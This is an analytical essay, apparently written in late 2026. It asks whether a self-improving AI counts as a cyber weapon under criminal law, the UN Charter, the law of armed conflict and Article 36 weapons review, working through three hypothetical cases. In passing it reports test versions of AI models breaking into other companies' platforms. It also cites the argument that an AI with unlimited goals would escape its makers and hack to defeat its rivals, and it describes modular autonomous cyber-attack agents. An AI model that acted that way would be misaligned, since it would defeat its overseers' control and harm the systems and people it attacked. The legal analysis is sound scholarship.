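# Self-improving AI as a cyber weapon: what national law, international law and the law of war say

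## The claim, the technology and the bodies of law

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the methods or systems that produce its successors, so each round may speed up the next. In a 2018 book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, the global catastrophic risk researchers Turchin and Denkenberger called this kind of AI a cyber weapon "from the legal and military points of view". A cyber weapon is software designed, intended or used to cause injury, death, damage or destruction, though lawyers dispute whether causing a loss of function is enough and whether code can be a weapon at all.

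The largest AI companies openly use their models to help build better ones as part of their business. If the resulting models count as weapons, the companies' engineers may be breaking domestic law, and a hostile military has some reason to view a data centre as it would a missile site.

### What Turchin and Denkenberger wrote

Most of the chapter is about strategy. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any AI whose goals have no limit in space or time will need to defeat its rivals, among them its own makers, nation states and other AI projects, and will therefore arm itself even if its makers meant it to be kind. The legal passage comes near the end and is only a few paragraphs long. Restated as premises, it runs like this:

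1. A self-improving AI is a cyber weapon or, when a hacker or some other non-governmental body makes it, a form of malware.
2. Building one is illegal at home, at least when the builders publicly declare that it is to take over the world and interfere with critical infrastructure (the systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, health care, finance and communications).
3. Building one is provocative abroad, much as it would be to build the doomsday machine of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, an imaginary device that destroys all human life automatically if anyone attacks its owner.
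4. Rival states that expect the project to succeed may strike first, by cyber or even nuclear means, and they may do so even if the project is private.

Premises 1 and 2 are about law, while premises 3 and 4 are about how governments behave, and governments sometimes break the law. Turchin and Denkenberger base their prediction of a first strike on the chess champion Garry Kasparov's rule that the side losing its advantage must attack. They name Russia, and to a lesser extent China, as states that might reason this way, and they list AI facilities, chip factories and scientists as possible targets. They write of "preventative" strikes in one paragraph and a "preemptive" strike in the next, but lawyers distinguish the two. Anticipatory self-defence is force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, and its legality is contested. A preventive strike responds to a danger that is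 not yet imminent, and the legal case for it is weaker still.

The subject also changes over the course of the passage. The sentence about illegality concerns a publicly declared attempt to build a system able to take over the world. The sentence about malware concerns superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human one in nearly every field. A few lines later, the claim is that "any self-improving AI" "may be classified" as a cyber weapon, which is more tentative but covers a much larger class of systems. A firm that uses one model to tune the training of the next has a self-improving AI of sorts, though it has not declared any plan to build a system that could take over the world.

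Turchin and Denkenberger seem to contradict themselves. They hold that a declared attempt would be illegal, and that even development might count as a cybercrime before it starts. In the next sentence they concede that current laws forbid only spreading computer viruses, not creating them. If that is right, and a self-improving AI is legally a virus, then building one in a sealed laboratory is lawful until it gets out. Their claim may still hold if the crime lies in the announced plan, as an attempt, a conspiracy or a threat, rather than in the code, or if some countries' malware laws are stricter than the concession allows. Turchin and Denkenberger make neither argument, and they cite no statute for the illegality.

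### How far self-improvement has come

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building the next model, inside companies and under human supervision. This differs from the older picture of self-improvement, in which a lone program rewrote its own code. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, grades AI's role in a task from AL0, where it has no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4 AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It was not fully autonomous in any area, and Anthropic said that recursive self-improvement had not arrived.

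OpenAI rates its models on its own risk scale. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated no model in that family "High" for self-improvement. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model OpenAI released at that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated "Critical", the top level, for cyber capabilities, as GPT-6 Astra already was in September. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol is Critical in cyber but below High in self-improvement. A model can therefore be dangerous as a hacker without being very good at improving AI, which makes it harder to infer a model's danger as a cyber weapon from its capacity for self-improvement.

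Test results support the cyber rating. GPT-6.2 Astra got its own instructions to run in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed the new model at the frontier for cyber capabilities. Yet no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

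AI that literally rewrites itself also exists, on a small scale. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model that edited its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and nobody appears to have replicated the result. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credits recursive self-improvement for his company's faster progress, but he uses the term more loosely, to mean AI that helps develop later models while people still oversee it.

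Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any of this speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data are mostly capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

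### Four bodies of law

Criminal law is the part of national law under which a state punishes people. Prosecutors have to show what a person did and, for most serious offences, what that person intended or knew. Much of premise 2 depends on whether they can prosecute someone who has built a system but not yet used it. Criminal law also has an international branch, but the International Criminal Court tries only natural persons, so it cannot try an AI or a company.

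The law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*) governs when a state may resort to force. Its core rules are Articles 2(4) and 51 of the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) forbids UN members to use force, or threaten it, against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the UN. A threat is a signalled readiness to use force, and it is unlawful if the force itself would be. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A state acting in self-defence must report to the Council at once, and its response must be necessary and proportionate.

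One article refers to the use of force and the other to an armed attack, which is a use of force grave enough in its scale and effects to give the victim a right of self-defence. On the International Court of Justice's reading, some uses of force are not grave enough to be armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. Apart from self-defence, the main lawful ground for force is authorisation by the Security Council. Neither article lists weapons, so calling an AI a weapon does not by itself determine whether either article applies.

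The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies once a conflict exists, and it binds both sides no matter who started it. *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, by Castel and Castel, sets out its main rules as they apply to autonomous machines. Fighters must distinguish civilians from military targets. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they expect, and they must follow the principles of military necessity and humanity. Even in peacetime, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. This duty, called weapons review, covers a technology only if it falls into one of those categories.

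State responsibility is the set of rules that determine when a state must answer for a breach of international law. Lawyers usually start from the articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under the rules of attribution, a state's conduct includes the acts of its own organs and those of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Castel and Castel write that victims may find it difficult or even impossible to attribute the acts of a fully autonomous machine that has escaped its owner's control. A state may also be at fault for failing to prevent harmful acts, since it has a duty of due diligence not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

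### What lawyers had written, and what came later

Turchin and Denkenberger called the creation of AI legally "underexplored". They said there were only a few publications on it, none of which discussed superintelligence, and named three: a 2017 paper by Mancini on the ethics of AI in the legal field, Etzioni and Etzioni's *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), and a 2017 work by Maia Alexandre on whether robots should have legal personhood, who should control them and how to tax them.

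The remark was already out of date as a statement about the whole field, because Castel and Castel had finished an article on superintelligence under international law by early 2016. They describe machines that repeatedly rewrite their own software until they surpass people, and they ask what states could do beforehand. They consider a ban unrealistic because attempts to block research have a poor record and the United States, China and Russia would all want the economic advantage. They would rather have UN members develop the technology together, as states did with the International Space Station. They would treat it legally as the common heritage of mankind, like the deep seabed, rather than as a weapon, and have an international authority license its peaceful use. However, they do not discuss Articles 2(4) and 51, so they do not answer the question of a first strike. They also give the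 2018 remark some support, since they note that most of the journal literature of their day dealt with autonomous weapons and not with superintelligence.

The chapter cites weak sources for its firmer legal statements. Turchin and Denkenberger cite two law journal articles, by Shackelford (2009) and Cohen (2010), for the claim that contemporary laws recognise cyberterrorism as an act of war. Such articles are evidence of what lawyers argue, and neither Charter provision uses "act of war" as its test. They cite Pistono and Yampolskiy's *Unethical Research* (2016) for the claim that superintelligence is malware "from a legal point of view". That paper is about how someone might create a malevolent AI and is not a legal authority. Their reference list omits the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Its second edition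 had appeared in 2017.

James Baker, a former judge, published *The Centaur's Dilemma*, a book on national security law and AI, in 2021. Afsah argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security* that states in a competitive world cannot ignore what AI makes possible, and he warns against regulating it as though it had a human will. He also distinguishes cyberspace, which is mainly about transmitting data, from AI, which is about making sense of them. This distinction counts against the malware label, because a virus has to spread to succeed, while an AI can improve itself and do everything its owner wants on a single company's machines.

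Strategists have discussed a first strike more directly than lawyers have. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the thesis that states will deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The thesis comes close to turning premise 4 into a theory of stability, and it leaves open whether the sabotage would be lawful.

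### Three test cases

Because the 2018 passage slides between different kinds of project, it helps to fix three and put the same legal questions to each.

**Case A** is a state programme in which a government's own engineers build a self-improving AI to seize control of a rival's power grid, banks and communications.

In **Case B**, a company trains a general-purpose model for ordinary customers. The model could do everything the system in Case A is meant to do, though nobody at the company intends it to.

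**Case C** is a private group with no government behind it. It announces that it will build an AI to take over the world.

Only Case C fits Turchin and Denkenberger's sentence about illegality as written, because nobody in the other two cases declares anything. The project in Case C also seems the least likely to succeed first. Mint reports that Alphabet alone is set to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other initiatives, which a hacker in a basement cannot match. Small groups can at least experiment, though, because the model that edited its own weights did so in a few hours on one graphics chip.

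Case A has the clearest purpose, and attribution is easy because the engineers work for the state. But a prosecution at home is hard to imagine, because the government that ordered the work would have to bring it.

Case B is the closest to the situation in late 2026, and probably the hardest. OpenAI sells a model that it rates Critical for cyber capabilities and restricts what customers may ask of it, but those restrictions do not address harm that no customer requests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a series of security incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems got into other companies' online platforms. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. A lawyer assessing Case B therefore has to ask what the company knew about its model as well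 as what it wanted.

The 2018 claim is about building such an AI, so all three cases start while the system is under construction, before it has been used against anyone.

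## Whether a self-improving AI counts as a weapon

### Weapon, means and method

The law of armed conflict uses three overlapping terms for what armies fight with and how they fight. A weapon is the thing that does the damage, such as a bullet or a bomb. Means of warfare include weapons and the equipment that supports them, such as the radar that guides a missile. A method of warfare is a way of fighting, and it may not involve a weapon. For example, starving civilians is a forbidden method, and an army can do it by cutting off their food.

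No treaty defines "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". Biller and Schmitt (2019), in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations*, examined the negotiating records of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires states to review new weapons, and found that the drafters had made no effort to define means or methods. Military manuals differ. The US Air Force defines a weapon as a device "designed to kill, injure, disable or temporarily incapacitate people", or to have similar effects on property. Australia's guide covers devices, "whether tangible or intangible", that are designed or intended to cause injury or damage in war, so it could include software. Britain's manual lists examples, from bayonets to nuclear weapons, but gives no definition. In 2011 the Pentagon told Congress that there was no international consensus on what a cyber weapon is.

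The best-known attempt at a definition is Rule 103 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the 2017 edition of the experts' guide to international law in cyberspace. Under the rule, cyber means of warfare are cyber weapons and their associated systems. The commentary extends this to any device or software "used, designed, or intended to be used to conduct a cyber attack". Cyber methods are the tactics, techniques and procedures by which people conduct hostilities. A cyber attack is an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The experts also counted a system as damaged if it stopped working for good or needed repair, but they could not agree about milder effects. Austria took up almost the same wording in 2024, according to CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, part of an online toolkit on cyber law.

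To count as a weapon, software therefore has to meet two conditions. It must be used, designed or intended for an attack, and the attack must be harmful enough. The ability to carry out an attack does not by itself meet the first condition, which is a problem for a claim about "any self-improving AI".

### Whether code can be a weapon at all

Biller, a US Air Force lawyer, and Schmitt, who had edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, reject the manual's answer for all software. They reviewed the ways accepted weapons do damage: blunt force, penetration, blast, heat, electricity, electromagnetic and sound waves, radiation, chemicals and disease. In each case, they argue, the weapon has a "terminal" effect, meaning that it harms the target directly. A club, for example, transfers its energy to the body it strikes. Code only sends data to another machine, and any harm comes from what that machine then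 does. If false commands make a turbine tear itself apart, the turbine has done the damage. Biller and Schmitt conclude that no cyber capability can be a weapon or a means of warfare, though a cyber operation can be a method of warfare.

Schmitt had earlier supplied an argument for the opposite view. *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, a 2013 article by William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force officer, gives the example of a program on a thumb drive that someone releases by pressing "enter". Pressing a key is not violent, but Boothby cites Schmitt for the view that what matters is the violent consequences that were designed or intended to follow.

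The law scholar David Fidler replied to the 2019 article by comparing code to germ weapons. He points out that governments have never much cared whether smallpox is a means of warfare or only a method, because they judge it by all the harm it does, direct and indirect. He suggests that the scale and nature of code's indirect effects should count too. The reply is strong because a virus such as smallpox does its damage largely by making the body's own cells work against it, much as sabotage software can make a turbine damage itself. If disease is direct enough to be a weapon, it is hard to see why such software could never be one.

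State practice is also slight evidence against Biller and Schmitt's view. Published positions from Germany, Finland, Switzerland, Australia and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) refer to cyber "means and methods" of warfare. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, this wording supports classifying each capability on its own facts. But the positions give no criteria for telling a means from a method, so the phrase may just be stock wording. Britain and the US Air Force now prefer the term "cyber capabilities".

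*Easier Said than Done* (2014), which draws on the experience of lawyers who advise commanders, concludes that it is impractical to treat every cyber technique as a weapon. It proposes looking instead at how people use a capability.

Whether a self-improving AI counts as a weapon affects whether a state must review it as a new weapon, and whether a 1907 rule against moving munitions across neutral territory applies to it. All the Tallinn experts regarded malware as a weapon, according to Biller and Schmitt. Most of them concluded that a country at war may not send malware through a neutral country's network, even in fragments. A minority compared malware to a telegram, which neutrals may carry, and the US *Law of War Manual* of 2016 agreed with the minority. The same disagreement would apply to a government that attacked its enemy with an AI model through cables in a neutral country.

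### Superintelligence as malware

If the Tallinn experts were right that malware is a weapon, Turchin and Denkenberger need only show in their 2018 chapter that a self-improving AI is malware. They claim that a superintelligence built by a hacker or another non-governmental group is malware, "something like a polymorphic virus" able to infect every computer in the world. They take the malware label from Pistono and Yampolskiy. A polymorphic virus keeps rewriting its own code so that security software cannot recognise it. The reasoning seems to be that a self-improving AI also rewrites itself and will be able to get into any machine, so it is malware and therefore a cyber weapon.

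A polymorphic virus and a self-improving AI both rewrite themselves, but the virus changes only its appearance and keeps doing the same job, while the AI changes what it can do. The AI can improve without hiding or spreading.

A self-improving AI might later infect every computer. Turchin and Denkenberger expect this because, they argue, an AI with unlimited goals must escape its makers and defeat its rivals. To escape, they write, the AI "may evolve the qualities of a cyber weapon", combining phishing with hacking. If it may evolve those qualities later, it does not have them merely because it is self-improving. Even if their prediction is correct, the AI would not yet be a weapon when its makers switched it on.

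Whether software is malware also depends a good deal on how people use it. Remote-control software is a routine tool for a company's IT department, but it is malware when a thief installs it. Some malware would also fail the Tallinn test. Spyware that silently copies files, for example, injures nobody and breaks nothing, so it does not carry out a cyber attack in the manual's sense. The experts' shared view of malware therefore makes most sense for malware that is destructive.

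Turchin and Denkenberger also argue from the military point of view, where their case is stronger. They define militarization as creating instruments "able to kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations", along with the strategy for using them. They observe that tanks can put out fires on oil rigs, so one cannot recognise an instrument of war by its hardware. Their definition depends almost entirely on what an instrument can do, so a sufficiently capable AI would qualify whatever its makers wanted.

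Soldiers use broader terms than lawyers. US doctrine defines a cyber attack as action in cyberspace that causes noticeable degradation, disruption or destruction there, or manipulation that leads to such effects in the physical world. Biller and Schmitt note that this definition covers operations that are not attacks in the legal sense. An officer could therefore call a program an attack tool when a lawyer would not call it a weapon. But even this broader definition covers only actions, so a model that has taken none does not meet it.

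### From ability to weapon

Only one of the definitions of a weapon that Biller and Schmitt collected relies on ability. It comes from a manual on air and missile warfare and covers things "capable of causing" injury or damage, but only if they are means of warfare "used in combat operations". The others depend on design, intention, adaptation or use. Biller and Schmitt argue that without such a requirement almost any object would be a weapon and weapons law would become unworkable. For example, a small club made for hitting people is legally a weapon, but a rock is not, even though a soldier can kill with one in hand-to-hand fighting, because nobody designed it for that.

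But Biller and Schmitt's rock example conflicts with Rule 103, because the rule also covers software that someone merely uses for an attack. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, try to separate design from use. Suppose an insurgent disables a self-driving car's crash avoidance and rams the gates of a military base with it. Lundgren and Wood would say that he used an autonomous car as an autonomous weapon, but that it remains a car. Likewise, a drone armed with missiles is still a weapon on a day when it only takes photographs. They admit that there may be good arguments on both sides, but they worry that if momentary use determines what counts as a weapon, rules for weapons will extend into civilian life or fail to cover actual weapons.

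The concern is greater for AI than for cars because thousands of people may be using one model at the same moment. If one customer's attack turned the model itself into a weapon, it would be a weapon for all of them. It seems better to apply "used" in Rule 103 to the particular copy or session that carried out the attack.

A sabotage program written only to make a certain type of pump destroy itself, much as Stuxnet did with Iranian centrifuges, is destructive in both purpose and effect. It is therefore a weapon under the Tallinn, Austrian and Australian wording. Only Biller and Schmitt's requirement that a weapon cause harm directly would exclude it.

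**A general model that can find and exploit flaws** is not a weapon by design, because defenders need the same skill. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, machines had to patch their own flaws while exploiting their opponents'. Vignard describes the contest in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and doubts that an inspector could reliably tell whether code is "militarized". OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber does not settle whether a model is a weapon either, because it is based on the model's capabilities rather than its purpose.

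Companies train models to program and test whether they can break into browsers, so the models' hacking ability is hardly an accident. But for a model to count as a weapon, its developer would have to intend it to cause damage as well as to have that skill. The case for calling it a weapon would be much stronger if the company rewarded it during training for wrecking power stations, and not just for finding the flaw that would let someone in.

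**An army could fit the same model with attack tools.** Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, call such systems autonomous cyber weapons and define them as fully autonomous agents that plan and execute cyber operations. They expect armies to build them from separate modules that gather information, look for flaws, write malware, deceive people and move through networks, with an operations module directing the rest. Writing before the incidents in which test models got into other companies' platforms, they thought existing AI tools could already handle, or nearly handle, every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker carries out the mission.

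The army's purpose makes the assembled agent a weapon. It is less clear whether the model inside it also becomes one. Biller and Schmitt hold that an ordinary truck with a rocket launcher bolted on is not a weapon system, because nobody designed the truck to launch rockets. A model that an army only connects to attack tools resembles the truck, while one that the army retrains for attack is more like the launcher. In either case, the copy the company still sells to accountants keeps its civilian character.

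Dubber and Lazar's example shows that the target also matters. A government tells the agent to disrupt an election, and the agent wipes the voter registration servers and their backups eight days before the vote. No one is hurt, and the machines may be physically intact. Lawyers dispute whether data count as an "object" that can be damaged, so the agent might fall outside Rule 103 in this case but clearly within it if its builders had aimed it at a waterworks. Dubber and Lazar think states will prefer to target electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of civilian deaths is a powerful means of coercion. The agent doesn't need to improve itself to do any of this, and they expect such agents long before superintelligence.

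Lundgren and Wood cite a distinction between an artefact's proper function, which its designer intends, and an accidental function, which a user gives it. If a model developed the ability to attack power grids in its eighth round of self-improvement, that ability might be neither. Lundgren and Wood recommend that definitions of particular systems state whether the system can rewrite its own programming or goals. But they would not include this in the definition of "autonomous weapon", because a system that can rewrite itself in this way could probably never pass legal review and the definition would decide the debate in advance.

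The AI's own goals might supply the missing intention. Lundgren and Wood would reject this because they think machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to law. Lawyers must then look for a person's intention, and no one can intend to use the ability before someone discovers it. If the developers discover it and develop it further for attack, the model becomes a weapon by design. If they discover it and keep selling the model for office work, they know of a danger but still have not intended an attack.

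Rule 103's commentary refers to software that is "used, designed, or intended" for an attack but does not specify by whom. Suppose a self-improving AI writes a sabotage program that no person asked for and releases it. The program looks like a weapon by design, even if a machine designed it. But the AI could produce such a weapon without being one, just as a factory that makes shells is not a shell. That would partly support Turchin and Denkenberger's position.

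### The three cases

Case A, in which a government's engineers build an AI to take over a rival's infrastructure, is the easiest to call a weapon. The AI has that purpose from the start, and a state's duty to review weapons applies even while it is still studying or developing them. The remaining doubt is whether the AI would cause enough harm, since seizing control of a network without breaking anything may not be an attack as the Tallinn Manual defines one. But anyone who plans to cut off a country's electricity can expect people to die, and equipment that needs repair counts as damaged. An AI built only to freeze bank accounts would be a more doubtful weapon. If Biller and Schmitt are right, even the AI built to take over infrastructure is not a weapon, though using it in a war could be a method of warfare.

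Case B, the commercial model with the same abilities, is not a weapon while the company is building it, even if its engineers know exactly how dangerous it is. Every definition that might apply requires a harmful purpose or a harmful use, though the engineers' knowledge may matter a great deal under other bodies of law. A defence ministry could make its own copy a weapon by adapting it for attack. Case B is the strongest objection to the 2018 claim that "any self-improving AI" may count as a cyber weapon, because that claim has to include ordinary commercial models, where most self-improvement is taking place.

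In Case C, a private group announces a plan to take over the world but may be unable to carry it out. The announcement could bring its software within Rule 103, since it is hard to imagine taking over the world without attacks that injure people or damage things. The air and missile warfare manual would exclude the software until it worked. A more basic problem is that both definitions cover means of *warfare*, and a private group in peacetime is not fighting a war. Prosecutors would turn to criminal law, which has its own definitions of hacking tools. Turchin and Denkenberger partly allow for this when they call a hacker's superintelligence "malware", though the word does not settle how criminal law would classify it either.

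### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments could settle some of this by treaty. They have come closest in their talks on lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which began in Geneva in 2014. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

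In practice, the talks on autonomous weapons have been about physical weapons. Vignard found in 2017 that diplomats discussed cyber operations in separate small, closed UN groups, and that almost nobody took part in both. The ICRC's working definition of an autonomous weapon covered any weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which did not rule out cyber systems. A 2012 US directive did rule them out, but people familiar with its drafting told Vignard that this was because dealing with cyber would have delayed an urgent policy. She advised against merging the two sets of talks, since cyber operations raise difficulties about concepts such as "territory" and "armed attack" that physical weapons do not.

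The UN expert group has since agreed on a description that, according to Lundgren and Wood, covers systems that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without a human operator stepping in. The description does not mention a physical machine, so an AI that shut down a hospital's electricity from inside a network might just fit it. However, Lundgren and Wood list purely cyber systems among the few whose lethality might be ruled out altogether, while Vignard points out that a cyber operation with physical effects could kill. Because the description is of autonomous *weapons*, it applies to a general-purpose model only if the model counts as a weapon in the first place. The talks are best read as not covering software that acts only in networks, although the wording does not firmly exclude it.

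The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, also without a treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states at the UN General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

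About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block whatever the experts propose in 2028.

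## Whether a weapon that changes itself can pass legal review

A state should check whether it could lawfully use any new weapon it builds. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s definition of a weapon, this applies to Case A, in which a government's engineers build a self-improving AI to seize a rival's power grid, banks and communications. The check assumes that soldiers will use the weapon the lawyers examined, but a self-improving AI may have become a different weapon by then.

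### Who reviews a weapon, and when

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how rigorous they are.

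The United States is not a party. The Pentagon reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and the US government denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. NATO CCDCOE's toolkit page *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* says the duty arguably applies to every state, because no state may use an illegal weapon. Buchan thinks the general duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict obliges all states to check a weapon before they field it, but not as early or as widely as Article 36 requires. If he is right, an American version of Case A could lawfully go without a review until shortly before use, while a British one would need a review from the study stage.

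American review policy covers weapons and weapon systems but not methods of warfare on their own. If Biller and Schmitt are right that code can never be more than part of a method, the policy would not cover Case A. The gap may not matter much in practice. Alec Tattersall, who has conducted weapons reviews for the Australian air force, and the weapons lawyer Damian Copeland discuss the subject in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). They count the United States and Britain among the states that seem to class cyber tools as methods but still accept that the tools need a full review.

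Article 36 does not specify who must carry out the review. Some states have standing committees, others leave it to a single official, and most of the Tallinn experts thought that a legal adviser's advice to a commander could replace a formal review. Buchan doubts that this would work for AI, because advisers in the field rarely have the technical knowledge or anyone to ask. Governments have also given little attention to how the duty applies to software. Vignard found in 2017 that diplomats had discussed Article 36 at length in UN talks on autonomous weapons but not in the UN expert groups on cyber operations.

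The review should begin when a state first studies the weapon, though it can be fairly light at that stage. It becomes more demanding during development, and the state must again be satisfied that the weapon is lawful before it enters service.

### Case A under review

Reviewers start by describing the weapon and its "normal or expected use". They do not have to imagine every possible misuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. For an autonomous cyber tool, Tattersall and Copeland say reviewers should describe how the software gets in, how it spreads, what triggers it, what does the damage and how the target is built. In Case A, the expected use is to seize the rival's infrastructure.

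The reviewers next check whether any treaty specifically bans the weapon, as one does for blinding lasers. No treaty bans autonomous cyber weapons as a class. They then apply the general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, severely damage the environment or are indiscriminate. An AI that attacks control systems is unlikely to break the rule on unnecessary suffering, which mainly protects soldiers from needlessly cruel injuries. The most serious obstacle to passing review is the rule on indiscriminate weapons.

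For a rifle, the review would largely end there. Soldiers decide whom to shoot, and reviewers presume they will do so lawfully. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption no longer holds when software makes some of those decisions. Reviewers must then test whether the weapon can tell military targets from civilian ones, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Engineers would have to turn these duties into numbers, such as 98 or 99% certainty that an object is a military target. That is easier for identifying a target than for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit.

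They propose testing such software in five stages. Reviewers check the code and training data, run the software against a copy of the target machine, and then test it on a simulated network. Next, they connect the simulation to a scale model with physical equipment. The last stage is a trial on a live network, perhaps without the damaging part. Case A's engineers could complete most of these stages, but they cannot rehearse on the rival's real grid, and they will not know everything connected to it. A live trial is also risky, because test versions of commercial models have already broken into other companies' platforms.

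A reviewer can approve a weapon for some uses and not others. Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that identifies soldiers accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can approve it for the first set of conditions and give commanders a checklist. Similarly, a reviewer might allow Case A's system to attack an air defence network but not the banks.

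### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires. Rule 105 of the *Tallinn Manual* applies the same two tests to cyber weapons. The tests concern what the weapon is capable of, so aiming a precise weapon badly does not make it fail them.

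Software that spreads by itself does not automatically fail them either, because the harm it does where it lands matters more legally than how far it spreads. Stuxnet spread well beyond the Iranian plant it was meant for, but its makers wrote it to cause damage only where it found a particular configuration of industrial equipment. The usual contrast is NotPetya, which began in Ukraine in 2017 and wiped computers at companies around the world. Tattersall and Copeland place it among the less discriminating kinds of malware.

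A reviewer has to find out whether the target is unusual enough for the software to recognise it. If the software attacks a component that hospitals also use, it needs some other way of telling an army's system from a hospital's. Tattersall and Copeland suggest restricting the software's use if the reviewer cannot work out how it spreads. A self-improving worm would be harder to review, because it might rewrite the trigger that had made it lawful.

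The software in Case A is meant to control civilian and military infrastructure together. If its operators can direct it at one substation that feeds an army base and confine the effects to that substation, it is not indiscriminate by nature, even if the government plans to use it indiscriminately. But the review also covers the expected use, and a plan to attack civilian objects is unlawful. A power station that supplies a base may be a military objective, but an ordinary high-street bank is not. Rule 112 of the manual also forbids treating several separate military targets within mostly civilian cyber infrastructure as a single target if that would harm civilians or their property. The reviewer should reject the plan, but might approve the same software for a narrower use. If the software worked only by taking over everything at once, it would probably be indiscriminate by nature as well.

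The government could reply that taking control of a grid is not an attack, because nothing breaks. The rules on indiscriminate attacks cover only acts of violence. But Buchan counts capturing or neutralising an object as violence, and under his view a takeover might qualify even if the power stayed on. He also notes that some states, including Austria, France and Japan, accept that an attack can include harm to how a network functions. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether effects this mild are enough. The reply is therefore strongest for a takeover that disrupts nothing, which would have little military use.

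### What self-improvement does to a review

The problem is less serious when a model improves its successor rather than itself. At the big AI companies, a model mostly helps to build its successor, and its own weights stay fixed once customers are using it. An army could treat each successor as a new weapon and review it before use. Lawyers might fall badly behind if a new version appeared every week, but they would have a fixed version to examine.

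A system that rewrites itself after legal review is much harder to assess, because test results apply only to the version tested. Buchan points out that even comprehensive testing has limits when a system keeps learning in service, and some commentators call such systems "unpredictable by design". The small open model described earlier restarted each session from its original weights, which is roughly what a reviewer would want. But a model with fixed weights may still gain abilities if it can write its own tools or keep notes between tasks.

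Tattersall and Copeland say reviewers must at least be able to predict or limit a weapon's effects, but need not know in advance exactly how it will cause them. An AI that chose among twenty ways of disabling a radar could pass if it always disabled the radar and had no other effect. This makes it easier to approve a system that gets better at a fixed task, but not one that acquires new tasks, which is what worries people about self-improvement.

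Lawyers have suggested broadly three ways of dealing with this.

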